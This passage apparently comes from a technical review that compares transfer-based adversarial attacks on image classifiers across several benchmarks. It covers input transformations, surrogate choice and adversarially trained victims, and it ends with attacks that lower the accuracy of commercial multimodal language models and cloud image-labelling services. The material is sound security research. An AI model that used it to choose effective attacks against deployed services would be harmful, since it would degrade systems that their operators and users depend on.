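Wang and colleagues sort attacks into six categories and warn that direct comparisons between categories may mislead. Because attacks from different categories can be combined, the researchers recommend comparing attacks within a category and testing how well they combine with those from other categories.

Results from Niu and colleagues show why combinations of attacks and input transformations need their own test. They added five transformations to GGS, their gradient-guided sampling attack, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. SSM, which randomly alters the image's frequencies, was the strongest of the five on its own. The averages cover nine models, including the surrogate.

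| Input transformation | Without GGS | With GGS |
|---|---|---|
| SSM | 74.2% | 80.7% |
| Admix | 54.8% | 85.5% |
| DI | 51.3% | 90.1% |
| SI | 46.8% | 90.1% |
| TI | 40.8% | 84.9% |

GGS alone scores 82.1%. Adding SSM lowers that score slightly, while adding SI or DI raises it by 8 points. Anyone using the middle column to choose a partner for GGS would pick the worst of the five.

However, the categories don't guarantee a fair comparison. They group MI-FGSM with VMI-FGSM, although the two use different numbers of gradient calls, and VMI-FGSM's use of noisy copies could also be classed as an input transformation.

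The advice matters most when an attack changes the surrogate. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it, and has the second-highest average of all the untargeted attacks in the benchmark (86.4%). It trails OPS on ordinary victims but beats it by 70.8% to 60.9% on the adversarially trained one. If this victim misclassifies 38.4% of the images without any attack, DRA fools it on about 53% of the rest, OPS on about 37%, and VMI-FGSM on 6%. DRA's result is evidence that a better surrogate helps, but it isn't evidence that DRA's update rule is better than those of other attacks.

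### TA-Bench's grid of combinations

In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues searched through combinations of input changes and update rules rather than ranking attacks one at a time. They used each of ten models as the surrogate. Each combination used one altered copy of the image per step, so 100 steps took 100 gradient calls.

The best combination, UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM, adds uniform noise to the image (UN), randomly drops half of the patches of the perturbation (DP), resizes and pads the image (DI²), shifts it (TI), and uses pre-gradient momentum (PI), which looks ahead along the previous gradient. It lowered the victims' accuracy to 42.42%, averaged over all ten surrogates. Replacing PI with NI gave 42.45%, and replacing it with MI gave 42.46%. The difference of 0.04 points between the best and worst of these is two images in 5,000 per victim. All three combinations use random numbers, so another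 seed could easily change their order.

The input changes matter far more. Every TA-Bench victim classifies the clean images correctly, so an attack's success rate is 100% minus the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images. The average success rate is 8.4% for plain I-FGSM, 12.4% for MI-FGSM and 57.6% for the best combination. For adversarial images generated on ResNet-50 alone, it rises from 12.2% with I-FGSM to 64.3% with the combination.

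Adding either SI or Admix to the best combination weakened the attack, raising the victims' average accuracy from 42.42% to 43.28% with SI and to 44.11% with Admix. Li and colleagues suggest that dropping patches and scaling the image together distort it too much for the surrogate. They kept every method's default settings, so a milder version of SI might still help.

The 0.9-point average effect of adding SI hides large differences between surrogates. SI lowered the success rate by 7.2 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate but raised it by 9.0 points with EfficientNetV2, another convolutional network.

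The effect of momentum also depends on the techniques it is combined with. Under a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, momentum hardly helps plain I-FGSM on ResNet-50, but adding it to the combination of noise, dropped patches, resizing and shifting raised the success rate from 53.5% to 57.3%. This supports the idea that momentum helps by averaging over random copies. With Swin as the source model, however, adding momentum lowered the same combination's success rate by 4.3 points.

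### Where the two benchmarks seem to disagree

Several of these results appear to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, but differences in settings explain most of the conflicts. The results in the table use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, except for the TA-Bench result in the last row, which is an average over ten surrogates.

| Question | TransferAttack | TA-Bench | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
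| How often does I-FGSM transfer? | 21.7% | 12.2% | ε of 16/255 against 8/255 |
| Does DRA's surrogate beat an ordinary one? | Yes, by a wide margin | Not if the ordinary one uses the best combination | ε, and the choice of baseline |
| Is NI-FGSM better than MI-FGSM? | Yes, by 1.9 points | No, it is 0.5 points worse | 10 steps against 100 |
| Does SI help? | It adds 10.4 points to MI-FGSM | It takes 7.2 points from the best combination | Five gradients per step against one, and the choice of baseline |
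| Does variance tuning help? | VMI-FGSM beats MI-FGSM by 15.7 points | It loses to plain averaging | A baseline with one gradient call per step against one with 20 |

The explanation for the first two rows is well supported, because Li and colleagues repeated their main test at 16/255. I-FGSM's success rate with ResNet-50 as the surrogate rose to 23.0%, close to the 21.7% in TransferAttack despite the different victims. With plain I-FGSM, DRA's rate rose from 51.5% to 86.6%, close to its average of 85.8% on the 12 TransferAttack victims. An ordinary ResNet-50 with the best combination beats DRA's surrogate at 8/255 (64.3% to 51.5%) but trails it slightly at 16/255 (84.7% to 86.6%).

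The evidence on NI-FGSM is less direct. Niu and colleagues also used ten steps, and NI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM by 2 to 5 points with all three of their surrogates. The look-ahead may matter more when an attack takes few large steps. But the benchmarks could also normalize the running sum differently, which changes how far NI-FGSM looks ahead. Running both attacks with the same code for 10, 30 and 100 steps would show whether the number of steps explains the difference.

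In TA-Bench, SI with a single copy per step and nothing else added improved I-FGSM's transfer success from ResNet-50 by 1.6 points. SI therefore helps a weak attack a little even without averaging, but it hurts one that already alters the image in four ways.

Neither benchmark compares TA-Bench's best combination with OPS or MEF, because Wang and colleagues left combinations out and Li and colleagues published before those attacks appeared. The comparison would be worth making because the combination has simple parts and needs only 100 gradient calls. Its 84.7% success rate at 16/255 is close to MEF's average of 86.7% on the seven ordinary TransferAttack victims, although the images and victims differ.

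### The surrogate can decide the ranking

Of the two feature attacks, FIA chooses what to disrupt by estimating which features matter from gradients on randomly masked images, while NAA estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. Li and colleagues ran both with I-FGSM as the base. The table shows their results converted to success rates.

| Surrogate | FIA, ε = 8/255 | NAA, ε = 8/255 | FIA, ε = 16/255 | NAA, ε = 16/255 |
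|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.5% | 29.7% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| VGG-19 | 28.1% | 21.6% | 51.7% | 55.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 19.7% | 36.1% | 33.7% | 59.3% |
| ViT-B | 23.9% | 35.0% | 41.4% | 65.3% |
| Average of all ten | 19.9% | 27.4% | 35.9% | 55.3% |

At ε = 8/255, FIA is the best attack only when the surrogate is ResNet-50 or VGG-19. At ε = 16/255, NAA is the best attack for all ten surrogates, with a 14-point lead on ResNet-50.

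Neither FIA nor NAA is useful on ResNet-50 when added to an already strong combination of attacks. Adding FIA to the best combination at 8/255 lowered its success rate from 64.3% to 61.8%, and adding NAA lowered it to 62.0%.

Li and colleagues conclude that vision transformers generally make better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks. With plain I-FGSM, however, ResNet-50 was the best of the ten surrogates. With the best combination, it came fourth, behind ViT-B (67.3%), ConvNeXt-B and BEiT-B but ahead of two other transformers, DeiT-B and Swin-B. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, although its design borrows from transformers. On 15 new victim models, eight of them transformers, all four transformer surrogates beat ResNet-50.

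Part of the transformers' advantage as surrogates comes from how researchers compute the average. Li and colleagues compared surrogates using SGM, which takes more of the gradient from the surrogate's skip connections. The other nine models averaged 31.97% accuracy when ResNet-50 was the surrogate and 28.80% when ViT-B was. Each average leaves out the surrogate itself, so the first includes ViT-B and the second includes ResNet-50. On the eight victims they share, the averages are 29.9% and 28.6%, which shrinks the gap from 3.2 points to 1.3.

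Which surrogate works better also depends on the victim. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-19 97.3% of the time and Swin-B 52.3% of the time, while those made on ViT-B fooled VGG-19 71.7% of the time and Swin-B 76.7% of the time. An attacker who expects the victim to be an older convolutional network should still choose a ResNet as the surrogate.

Transfer also depends on the attack. On the seven victims that Niu and colleagues used for both surrogates, MI-FGSM averaged 31.0% from ResNet-50 and 43.4% from ViT-B. With GGS, ResNet-50 averaged 82.7%, slightly higher than ViT-B's 81.3%. A strong attack apparently removes most of the surrogate-specific detail that makes a plain attack on ResNet-50 transfer badly.

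Changing the surrogate also reversed one of the rankings. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, VMI-FGSM beat GI-FGSM, the variant with large early steps, by 12 points. With ViT-B, GI-FGSM led narrowly, 54.5% to 53.9%, and used far fewer gradient calls.

### Adversarially trained victims

Most transfer papers mainly test ordinary victim models. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked both ordinary and adversarially trained models using 5,000 ImageNet images, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction. Their surrogate was an ordinary WideResNet-50-2, a wider version of ResNet-50. VNI-FGSM in the table is VMI-FGSM with a look-ahead.

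| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 88.8% | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| DI | 94.6% | 12.1% | 2.2% |
| TI | 83.5% | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 94.8% | 12.7% | 1.9% |
| VNI-FGSM | 96.9% | 13.2% | 1.7% |
| Admix | 98.3% | 14.2% | 2.7% |

The first two columns probably come from a larger ε than the last, since their rates on an adversarially trained model are five to eight times as high.

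TI is the weakest of the six on the ordinary model and the strongest on the adversarially trained ones. The TransferAttack results are similar: adding TI to MI-FGSM helped against four of the five defences but only two of the seven ordinary models, Inception-v3 and ViT, and by less than two points on each. TI was designed for attacking defended models, and these results are consistent with that purpose.

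At 4/255, the differences between the attacks are tiny. VMI-FGSM changed the prediction on about ten more of the 5,000 images than MI-FGSM did, and at its usual settings it needs 21 times as many gradient calls. TI changed the prediction on about 55 more images than MI-FGSM, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

The model is still vulnerable, even though attacks transferred from an ordinary surrogate rarely succeed. At the same ε, white-box AutoAttack succeeded 43.8% of the time on Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50. Square, which needs no surrogate but sends many queries to the victim, succeeded 16.1% of the time.

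Djilani and colleagues also ran MI-FGSM with five times as many steps, which raised its success rate from 88.8% to 93.8% on the ordinary ResNet-50 and from 10.5% to 12.7% on the adversarially trained one. The extra steps therefore didn't make MI-FGSM overfit in this test, although the surrogate and the victims were closely related models. The gains are small for five times the computation.

Attacks transfer better when the surrogate resembles the victim. For adversarially trained victims, switching to an adversarially trained surrogate raised success by an average of 6.4 points. The GHOST attack's success rate against Swin-L, the strongest defended model, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Djilani and colleagues compared input gradients on 1,000 images and found that adversarially trained models had gradients more similar to each other's than to those of ordinary surrogates, even across very different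 architectures. This directly supports the account of transfer in which the surrogate's and victim's gradients need matching signs.

Against an ordinary ResNet-50, Djilani and colleagues' adversarially trained surrogate did worse than their ordinary one by an average of 35 points. But Jiang and Chen found that attacks from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 transferred much better to ordinary victims than attacks from an ordinary surrogate. The difference in ε probably explains much of this disagreement, since Djilani and colleagues used 4/255 and Jiang and Chen used 16/255. When Li and colleagues tested both kinds of surrogate with the best combination, the adversarially trained one scored 57.0% and the ordinary one 64.3% at 8/255, but at 16/255 the adversarially trained one scored higher, with 90.3% compared to 84.7%. This is likely because, on many images, small changes can't fool an adversarially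 trained surrogate, so the attack makes little progress. The choice of victims may also matter, because Djilani and colleagues attacked a network closely related to their ordinary surrogate, while three of Jiang and Chen's four victims had much newer designs.

A high white-box ranking doesn't always predict robustness to transfer attacks either. One of the nine defended models mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. It ranked second on RobustBench, but MI-FGSM, DI and VMI-FGSM fooled it more often than they fooled the much lower-ranked ResNets. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network makes the mixture vulnerable to adversarial images made with ordinary surrogates.

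### Commercial models

Niu and colleagues extended the comparison to five multimodal language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded. They attacked ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ViT-B together and asked the commercial models to classify the resulting images. Average accuracy was 79.2% on clean images, 74.7% under MI-FGSM, 74.2% under NI-FGSM, 70.0% under VMI-FGSM and 47.5% under GGS. The attacks ranked in the same order as on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but the three older ones lowered accuracy by only 9.2 points at most.

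The tests also covered the image-labelling services of four Chinese cloud companies. VMI-FGSM was stronger than the older MI-FGSM on three of the four, although average accuracy was slightly lower under MI-FGSM (31.1%) than under VMI-FGSM (32.2%). MI-FGSM's lower average is due to Huawei's service, where accuracy was 25.0% under MI-FGSM but between 47% and 50% under NI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and GI-FGSM. MI-FGSM is so similar to NI-FGSM that a gap of 25 points is more likely to be an error, or a change in the service between tests, than a real difference between the attacks.
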